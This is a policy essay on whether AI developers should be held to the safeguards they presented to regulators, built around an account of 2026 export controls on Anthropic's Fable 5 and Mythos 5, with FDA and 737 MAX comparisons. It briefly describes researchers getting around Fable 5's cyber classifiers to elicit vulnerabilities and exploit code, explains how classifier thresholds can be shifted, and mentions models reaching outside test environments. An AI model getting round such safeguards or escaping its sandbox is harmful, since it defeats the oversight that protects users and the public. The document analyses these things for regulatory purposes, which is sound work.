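# Whether AI developers should be held to the configurations and safeguards they presented to regulators

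## What developers present to regulators, and the Fable 5 case

When a company releases a powerful AI model, it usually tells the public, and increasingly governments, how it will offer the model, what measures it has put in place against misuse, and what its tests showed. Officials, customers and outside researchers rely on that description when they judge whether the release is safe enough. After the release, the company rewrites the model's instructions, swaps in a newer version, gives more people access, and adjusts the filters that annoyed paying customers. A few months later, the system in use can differ a good deal from the one the company described, sometimes for the better.

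Regulators and courts then have to decide whether the developer should be held to what it presented, and what that would mean for a product that changes every few weeks.

### One model, several products

A language model is at bottom a very large file of numbers, its weights, which training fixes. Nobody uses weights on their own. People use a *configuration*, meaning everything that fixes how the deployed model behaves:

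- the model version, that is, which set of weights is running;
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation;
- the tools the model can operate, such as a web browser or a terminal;
- the reasoning budget, or how much work the model may do before it answers;
- the filters around it, above all *classifiers*, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block the harmful ones;
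- the people who may use it.

The *presented configuration* is the configuration the developer described to a regulator or in a published safety document. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as a classifier, monitoring, restricted access, or training the model to refuse certain requests. Most safeguards are part of the configuration, so an ordinary product update can change them.

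A model with the same weights can respond to the same request very differently depending on its configuration and safeguards. For example, a user might paste in the source code of an online shop and ask what is wrong with its security. If the system prompt confines the model to questions about parcels and refunds, the model will decline. If the prompt is for a programming assistant, it will list the suspicious lines. With a terminal, it can also run the shop's software to find out which of those lines are real vulnerabilities, and with a larger reasoning budget it will work through many more possible faults before answering. The developer might also add a classifier that scores each request between 0 and 1 for likely harm and blocks everything at or above a threshold. If this request scores 0.4, a threshold of 0.3 will block it, while a threshold of 0.5 will let the user get the full list.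 Access also matters, because the list helps owners fix their code if only people who have shown that they own it can log in, but on the open web attackers can use it too.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described them as one underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. It called Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities the strongest of any model in the world. But Fable 5, with its classifiers set to block, made no progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking, though nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests. Reasoning budgets also vary between products. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of a later version, that model starts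 at high effort in the company's programming tool and at medium effort on its chat site.

### The documents, and how far they bind

The document most readers will know is the *system card*, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, drew on Fable 5's card to describe cyber safeguards that work in two stages. The first check screens the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for signs of misuse. A classifier then makes the final decision on anything the first check flags. Anthropic concluded in the card that breaking these safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. A system card is mainly a report of what the developer built and found, and lawyers can dispute whether it is also a promise.

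A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. As an illustration (not Anthropic's text), a safety case for a product like Fable 5 might argue that the underlying model could help people break into computer systems, but that the public can reach it only through classifiers, which skilled testers mostly failed to defeat after many hours of trying. It might add that monitoring would catch an attacker who spread an attack over many requests, and conclude that public release therefore gives attackers little that they lack today. That conclusion would no longer follow if the developer removed the monitoring or opened a second route to the model without classifiers, even if the weights and system card stayed the same.

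For each model, signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's regulator, the AI Office, a safety and security report called a *Model Report*. California law requires large developers to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, their own written rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk.

How tightly a developer is bound by what it presents depends on its legal situation. Sometimes it only has to publish a document, which no official has to read. Sometimes it has to file the document with a regulator, who can ask questions and may be able to investigate, but whose agreement it does not need. And sometimes, like the maker of a new medicine, it cannot release the product until an official agrees, and the official can attach conditions.

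Most AI law today requires developers to publish or file information. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 on advanced AI set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government, which can include up to 30 days of government access before a release. The law firm Spencer Fane noted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but on June 12 Anthropic needed a license.

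### The June 2026 export controls

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told customers that it planned to change the model's safeguards. It had set the classifiers cautiously, so they would catch some harmless requests, and it planned to reduce these false positives as soon as possible after launch. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is the training of a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic said they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they did, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead and the user saw a notice. A public bounty for weaknesses produced over 1,000 hours of testing and no universal jailbreak, a technique that opens up a whole class of blocked behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

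Anthropic changed one part of the configuration within two days. This was a safeguard against using Claude to develop competing models, which made Fable 5 give less effective help without telling the user. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the company's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. By June 11, Willison was quoting an apology in which Anthropic called the invisible design "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Few people would want a law on safeguards to make that kind of correction harder.

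On Friday, June 12, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on both models in a letter to Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21pm and complained that it contained no specifics about the national security concern. Anthropic now needed a license to export or transfer either model, and the rule covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

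The order stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a weakness in Fable 5's cyber safeguards. They got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. The importance of the finding is disputed. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had every reason to play the finding down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, Lutnick's letter cited a different danger, that military intelligence users in China, Russia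 or other countries of concern would deploy the models.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains why the order's legal basis was unusual. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute that permits interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and on a rule that lets Commerce inform a single company that it needs a license because its goods might reach foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also told industry in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over such use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. S&P Global (2026) reported that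 when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, was asked about the order in Congress in July, he replied that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. Commerce's threat to demand a license again is the main thing holding Anthropic to the promises it later made, and that threat is weaker if Commerce had no power to demand a license in the first place.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts at more than 100 US institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. This order is understandable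 because the safeguard that mattered for Mythos was its user list, which the government could inspect.

OpenAI faced a similar restriction without a formal order. It had shown the government its next model, GPT-5.6, and on the same day, June 26, it announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards wider availability, and Axios reported its complaint that such reviews were not sustainable. No statute required OpenAI to ask for permission, but the government's request settled who could use the model, which is one part of its configuration.

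### The June 30 letter

On June 30, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the decision rested on the department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented by" the two models, wording Lutnick also posted on X. Diversion is the export-law term for goods ending up with the wrong users. Lutnick added that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

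Lutnick's letter went to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and named three commitments by the company. According to Spencer Fane's summary, Anthropic would look for security risks on its own initiative and address them, help the government work out protocols and standards for present and later models, and tell officials about malicious activity. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) instead paraphrased the first commitment as a duty to detect and *report* security risks. The difference matters because a company could meet a duty to report risks, unlike a duty to address them, without doing anything about its safeguards.

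Lutnick also reserved Commerce's right to reconsider the decision and reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane pointed out that this reservation came with no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right for Anthropic to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are not public.

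Neither summary of the three commitments mentions a classifier, but Anthropic's statement of the same day does. Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behavior in the Amazon report, and it stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also wrongly flagged more requests during routine coding and debugging. Those requests would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being, and the company promised in a post on X to refine the classifiers "over the coming weeks" to better distinguish misuse from legitimate work. Anthropic thus announced on the day the controls ended that it would loosen the safeguard that had helped to end them.

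Anthropic's explanation of how it sets its classifiers makes this seem less brazen. It ranks cyber requests from clearly safe to clearly harmful and deliberately sets the boundary for blocking too far towards the safe end. The classifier therefore blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. If an attacker finds a trick that moves the boundary a little, only requests within that margin get through. Anthropic's view was that the Amazon technique had done only this. By this account, a better classifier can allow ordinary programmers more of these harmless requests and still stop everything dangerous. That depends on whether the classifier did get better, which an outsider cannot learn from the announcement. Anthropic did report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had examined the old and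 new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department thought well of the safeguards over which another part had taken the product off the market.

Anthropic's statement also contained four undertakings towards the government, more detailed than the letter's three. Two of them concern money, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. The other two touch later changes directly:

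- For models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, designated officials would get early access to the model and to its safeguards, and could test both before broad release.
- When a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse came to light, Anthropic would notify the government and share the new safeguards it built in response, so that others could test them.

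These cover a new model and a repair. They do not clearly cover a *loosening change* to a model already on sale, meaning one that weakens a safeguard or widens use, when the developer makes it only because customers complained.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic made a change of that kind on August 7, in biology rather than cybersecurity. At launch, Fable 5 had blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed this. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the list of rules that separates allowed from blocked content, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, retrained the classifier on new examples, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Biology requests that went to a fallback model fell by about 85%. The fallback had also changed from Opus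 4.8 to Opus 5, so users who still triggered the classifier got a stronger substitute. The announcement does not mention any government role in the update.

Anthropic changed the cyber safeguards on September 1, when it released Fable 5.1. It told users of its programming tool to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards, partly because the new ones are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and partly because the company now allows more. Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs still go to the Opus models. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, so some of the behavior that Anthropic had lost 18 days over was now, at least in outline, permitted.

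Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic again offered one model in two versions, with Mythos open to organizations that pass a verification program (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cyber blocks fell by about another 60% compared with Fable 5.1, and biology blocks by about 40%. Opus 4.8 still answered the cyber requests that Fable could not. The fallback therefore remained, and the only temporary part of the June arrangement was sending routine coding work to Opus 4.8.

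The two cyber figures probably don't measure quite the same thing, since the September number is per session in one tool and the November one comes from early testing across three products. If they did, multiplying them (0.4 × 0.4) would leave 16% of the original blocks, or about one in six. A larger problem is that a count of blocks doesn't measure how much protection is left. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are attacks, and that the old classifier blocked 95 of them along with 20,000 harmless requests. A new one that blocks only 8,000 harmless requests has cut blocks by about 60%, whether it still stops 95 attacks or only 40, because attacks are such a small share of everything blocked.

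For that reason, the evidence on robustness matters more than the headline number. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organizations, along with automated testing by the security firm Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. For Fable 5.2, it said the safeguards were just as robust as before. These are Anthropic's summaries of its own tests. They may be accurate, but outsiders can't use them to compare the November classifier with the one from June 30.

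A less prominent change concerned monitoring. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Business customers objected. In September the company announced a replacement that would store the data in customers' own clouds and run automated checks there. Until the replacement was ready for them, eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention. In November it was still in a private trial, and eligible customers who had not adopted it could continue without retention. The classifiers still ran for these customers, but there was no stored record of the kind Anthropic had wanted for spotting slow or novel attacks. The safety case sketched earlier includes that record as one of its steps.

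However, Anthropic tightened its defenses against distillation in both releases, and it reported that the newer models were also less likely to reach outside their test environments.

There is no public confirmation that anyone at the Commerce Department agreed to the looser classifiers or was told about them in advance. The announcements of August and September don't mention the department approving them. Help Net Security named three outside testers of the model behind Fable 5.2, none of them part of the department: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR. Anthropic did develop its biology access program in partnership with the government, and was coordinating with it on which organizations could have Mythos 5.1. In September Teresa Carlson, the company's head of public sector, spoke of having worked "very closely with the White House" on releasing the models quickly, as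 FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reported. Given what Anthropic had undertaken in June, CAISI may well have tested Fable 5.1's safeguards before release, but this has not been publicly confirmed either.

### What Anthropic owed

Legally, Anthropic never received an approval with conditions. Commerce demanded a license and then stopped demanding one, so Anthropic has no license terms to violate. Its only legal risk under the letter is that Commerce could demand a license again. However, Lutnick used the word "approve" on X, and people usually approve the version of a product in front of them, which on June 30 was Fable 5 with the new classifier.

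If the bargain required Anthropic to keep that classifier, Anthropic broke the bargain on September 1, when it opened up vulnerability hunting. The word "now" in Lutnick's decision supports this reading, because it tied the decision to the models as they stood. But Anthropic announced the same day that the classifier would change within weeks, which counts against this reading.

Anthropic may instead have owed a level of protection, which it could reach however it liked. This reading best fits Anthropic's own language, because when it loosens a classifier, it is careful to add that the safeguards are as robust as before. But holding Anthropic to a level of protection requires a way to measure it. The only figure Anthropic attached to the new classifier was the 99%, which concerns one technique, and the published wording of the letter contains no figure.

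Read literally, the three commitments come closest to a duty to cooperate. Under such a duty, Anthropic could loosen its safeguards considerably as long as it dealt with the risks it found and kept officials informed. Commerce could still act, since it can always say that circumstances have changed, but its remedy would be the one it used in June, which shut out every user over a weakness that may have been minor. This leaves the question of whether Anthropic, when it loosened the classifier in September and again in November, was bound to keep the classifier Commerce had seen, to maintain the protection that classifier gave, or only to cooperate.

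## The case for tying approval to one configuration

On the strictest view, Anthropic should have kept the classifier Commerce had seen until Commerce had examined its replacement. The reasoning is that a test result is evidence about the system that was tested, so permission based on that result should cover only that system. A developer that wants to make a significant change would have to ask for permission again, with new evidence.

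Suppose a classifier blocks every request it scores at 0.3 or above, and testers send it 500 hacking requests without getting anything useful back. The developer then raises the threshold to 0.5 because customers are complaining. The 500 results are little help with requests that score between 0.3 and 0.5, because the classifier blocked all of those and nobody saw what the model would have written. The change may be harmless if the model is bad at such tasks, but someone has to run the new configuration to find out.

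Supporters can add that retesting matters more for AI than for most products, because nobody can read a retrained classifier's weights and work out which attacks it will now miss. A structural engineer, by comparison, can calculate how a thinner beam will affect a bridge. The developer also chooses when to make each change, and its customers mostly ask it to block fewer requests.

### Who has argued for licensing

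The lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early proposal in his 2017 law review article *An FDA for Algorithms* for an agency, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that could keep some algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how openly OpenAI argued for licensing and how far American politics then moved away from it.

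The idea came up again in 2026. In a September 16 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment.

These advocates have said much more about the first approval than about later ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), which treats licensing as one option among several, does call for developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges after release. That approach suits a surprising discovery about an old model better than a deliberate change to its filters. The detailed rules on changes come from older industries.

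### Medical devices

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a high-risk device, such as an implanted defibrillator, applies to the FDA for premarket approval. It describes the design and manufacturing process and submits its test results, usually including trials in patients. If the FDA is satisfied, it issues an approval order for that device and can attach conditions. Section 814.80 of the device regulations forbids the company to make, package, store, label, distribute or advertise the device in a way inconsistent with those conditions.

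Under section 814.39, the company generally has to file a supplement and wait for FDA approval before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. Examples in the regulation include new uses, different components and different performance specifications. The nominal review time is 180 days, though the FDA has a quicker procedure for minor changes to design or software. If a change doesn't affect safety or effectiveness, the company can mention it in a periodic report instead. For a short list of changes that make a device safer, such as a stronger warning or an extra quality test, the company may go ahead once the FDA has acknowledged the supplement.

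So the strict rule doesn't stop a product from changing. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, writing in the medical journal JAMA in 2014, counted 77 original approvals of implanted heart devices between 1979 and 2012, followed by 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 per original approval. In a sample of significant design changes from 2010 to 2012, fewer than a quarter came with new data from patients. A series of approved changes can therefore make a defibrillator very different from the one in the original trial. A licensing regime for AI would have the same weakness if officials compared each new configuration only with the last one.

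### How aircraft designs get approved

A new type of airliner needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer and the agency settle which safety rules apply, then the manufacturer shows by analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets each of them. The FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. The certificate covers a *type design*, meaning the drawings and specifications that define the aircraft, and every aircraft that leaves the factory must match it.

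A manufacturer that wants to alter the design must first classify the change as minor or major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. The manufacturer can get minor changes approved by a simplified method agreed with the FAA. All other changes are major and need supporting data and FAA approval. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate.

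The rules also contain a test that AI regulators could adopt almost unchanged. A manufacturer that changes an old design can often follow the old safety standards, but it generally must meet the latest ones if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 has had a type certificate since 1967, and Boeing sought approval for the 737 MAX as an amendment to that certificate. The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted higher and further forward. In some maneuvers, the engines made the nose rise too easily to meet the FAA's handling rules. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

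MCAS was originally designed to work only in fast, tight turns that airline pilots hardly ever fly. It activated only when the g-force was high and a sensor measured a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. Test flights in early 2016 showed that the plane also handled poorly at low speed, close to a stall. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabilizer has to move further at low speed to have the same effect.

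A false reading from one sensor could now activate MCAS shortly after takeoff. The 2.5-degree limit understates how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, because it applied to each activation. If the pilot corrected the stabilizer and the false reading continued, MCAS moved it again. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the stabilizer's full nose-down travel was just under five degrees, and that the safety analysis Boeing had given the FAA still listed a limit of 0.6 degrees.

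The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the MCAS redesign, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. On March 30, 2016, while the redesign was under way, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane asked those training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They agreed, knowing only about the older version. The Justice Department later charged Boeing with deceiving them. After the crashes, an FAA spokesman said the redesign had not triggered a new safety assessment because it did not affect flight at high cruising speeds, which the agency considered the most critical phase.

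The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights a false sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly. The FAA then grounded the plane for 20 months, until Boeing changed the software so that it compared two sensors and activated only once per event.

A panel of aviation authorities from ten countries, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS. Information about the system had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other, so it was hard for anyone there to see what the whole system could do. The House transportation committee was harsher in 2020, blaming production pressure and a culture of concealment at Boeing as well as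 weak oversight by the FAA. Boeing had a strong reason to play the system down because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. Boeing maintained that the FAA had considered the final configuration of MCAS during certification.

Boeing redesigned MCAS about a year before the FAA approved the plane, so this was not a case of a company changing an approved product without permission. The problem was that the FAA approved one version while part of the evidence, and some of its own officials' understanding, concerned another. This supports the strict view's central claim about evidence. It also shows how little the rule achieves by itself, since aviation already had one of the strictest approval systems in the world.

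Correcting the 0.6 in the documents might not have saved the plane either. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to an MCAS failure, and an analysis with the right number but the same assumption could still have passed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash, including a badly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance records.

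Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now give the FAA the details, failure modes and safety assessment of any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilots, and report any design changes to such systems. The FAA must set several milestones during certification to check whether a system has changed enough to count as new. Congress also limited what the FAA may delegate before reviewing the assumptions about how pilots will react. It kept the existing approval system and focused mostly on ensuring that officials have a current description.

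### The bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills, none of which is law. Each would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, comes closest to the strict view. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues note would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Their account of the bill covers a model's release but does not mention later changes. That omission matters because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. If a license attached to the model, approval of Fable 5 with its classifiers would also cover Mythos 5 with some of them lifted. To put the strict view into law, Congress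 would have to license a configuration, including the classifiers and the rules on who may use it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An on-site evaluator would have a good chance of hearing that the company was about to loosen a classifier. Whether anyone could delay the change would depend on whether the final text treats an altered safeguard as a new deployment. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months.

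Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan published a section-by-section summary on November 19. A week later, she had not released the bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The July version, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, does deal with modified models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a *substantial modification* as a significant change in a model's deployment that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples all add something: a new way to fine-tune the model, the release of its weights or a new feature. They don't include removing or weakening a safeguard, though the general wording could cover it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have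 180 days to write more precise criteria.

If a change counted as substantial, the developer would have to publish a report on the model's restrictions and the results of any risk assessments before or when it deployed the modified model. The developer could redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from the public copy, but the Under Secretary would get the full report. Officials would learn of a significant loosening of the restrictions by the day it took effect, but the developer could go ahead without needing anyone's approval.

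The July bill's emergency powers are its closest equivalent to conditions of release. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the conditions for lifting the order and lift it once the developer had met them. Under such a law, Lutnick could have named a better classifier as the condition in June. But after lifting the order, he could not have required the developer to keep that classifier, and to act against a later loosening he would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk again. The bill defines such a risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Amazon finding would probably not have met that test even for the original order.

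Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline of his own on November 30. Its contents, as summarized in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, include:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent safety testing, with government authority to block unsafe models;
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like that of employees;
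- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor.

This is a large step towards approval before release. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an earlier draft bill from Anthropic, under which the government could have halted a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. But Amodei's safeguards, too, mostly apply to new models. Only the resident evaluators would clearly still be in place when the company adjusted a filter three months later.

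Some members of Congress want much more. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require companies to get government authorization to develop or distribute the most advanced models, and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies, with approval of high-risk systems before release. Her proposal would also cover later changes, at least indirectly, because executives would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

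### Whether a regulator could keep up

The main objection to the strict view is that AI companies change their products all the time, sometimes every week, and a regulator that had to approve each change would never catch up. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that favors a market of independent verifiers. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, he said that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with" and that writing perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work.

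The agencies are also small or don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to evaluate models before release constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace. The July FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to the new Under Secretary, but according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill creates that official's office in a single line of its definitions.

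Supporters reply that only significant changes need review, as with medical devices and aircraft. They have a good case, at least on the volume of filings. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each filed one significant change a month, the regulator would receive about 60 filings a year. The FDA approved an average of about 170 supplements a year for implanted heart devices alone.

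Speed is a harder problem, because a review that took the FDA's nominal 180 days would often end after the product had been replaced. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 12 weeks and Fable 5.1 after another 10. Even in medicine, some legislators find the FDA's current procedure too slow for AI. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a draft by Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the FDA evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis. An AI regulator would need to decide within days or weeks, probably by running automated tests on each new configuration a developer submitted.

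Someone also has to decide which changes are significant. The device regulation leaves that mainly to the company, and the MCAS redesign was not reassessed because it didn't count as significant under a similar test. Regulators can agree on criteria or a change plan with the company beforehand, but the more they rely on the company to apply them, the less strict the rule becomes.

A sensible rule would let *tightening changes*, which strengthen a safeguard or narrow use, take effect immediately and have the regulator test them afterwards. A developer that discovers an attack on a Friday shouldn't have to leave the system vulnerable until an official is back at work. The later test matters because a change meant to improve safety can introduce new risks. Boeing added MCAS to meet a safety rule, and a retrained classifier can stop the attack that prompted it but miss others that the old one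 caught.

### Fable 5 under a strict rule

If this rule had been in force on June 30, Commerce would have approved a specific package: Fable 5's weights, the new cyber classifier, the existing biology classifier, Opus 4.8 as the fallback, 30-day retention of traffic, and access for the general public.

The biology update of August 7 would then have needed a supplement, because it loosened the classifier and introduced a stronger fallback. Fable 5.1 was a new model version and was allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic would have had to file again before September 1, and again before releasing Fable 5.2 in November. It would also have needed approval before exempting eligible customers from data retention. Anthropic could have released the tighter defenses against distillation immediately.

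That makes four filings in 19 weeks, or fewer if Anthropic had combined the retention change with a new version. The company may have made many smaller adjustments without announcing them, but most of those would presumably have belonged in a periodic report. With each filing, Anthropic would have had to give officials the new classifier and evidence of how many attacks it missed.

Requiring approval would have delayed updates, including for harmless users. On the FDA's nominal timetable, a biology update filed on August 7 would be approved on February 3, 2027. Until then, researchers with ordinary biology questions would keep getting answers from an older model. If officials could decide in two weeks, the same update would be approved on August 21.

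A two-week wait seems reasonable for a change like the one in September, given what had happened in June, but it is harder to defend for routine work on a classifier that was wrongly interrupting programmers.

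## The case for agreeing in advance which changes are allowed

Much of that routine work is predictable. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it already knew that the classifiers blocked too many harmless requests and that it would loosen them. A regulator can settle in advance which changes the developer may make, which tests each change must pass, and how much worse the results may get. Once the regulator has accepted such a list, it is called a *change plan*, and the developer can make any change within it without asking again.

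People who favor this approach want to hold developers to agreed limits on change rather than to the exact product they presented. They can accept the strict view that a test result is evidence only about the system tested, but they argue that the regulator can also approve in advance how the developer will produce evidence about changed versions.

For example, Commerce and Anthropic could have agreed on June 30 that Anthropic could retrain Fable 5's cyber classifier to reduce false alarms. They could have required that the new version still stop the Amazon technique in 99% of cases, do no worse on a secret set of attacks held by CAISI, and go to CAISI a week before release. Anthropic could then have spared programmers many interruptions within weeks, as it had promised. But the agreement wouldn't have covered letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, because that changed what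 the classifier was supposed to block.

### The FDA's change plans

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, which doesn't suit AI. US device law has allowed change plans since December 2022, when Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer needs no supplement or other new filing for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorized.

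The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), nonbinding guidance reissued in August 2025, recommends that the plan have three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. It also wants to know how often the company expects to update the device and whether software will make the changes automatically. The changes should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and the device must keep its intended use. Retraining on new data from the same kind of patient can qualify, but a new use usually can't, because the FDA would find it hard to judge in advance whether the device would still be safe.

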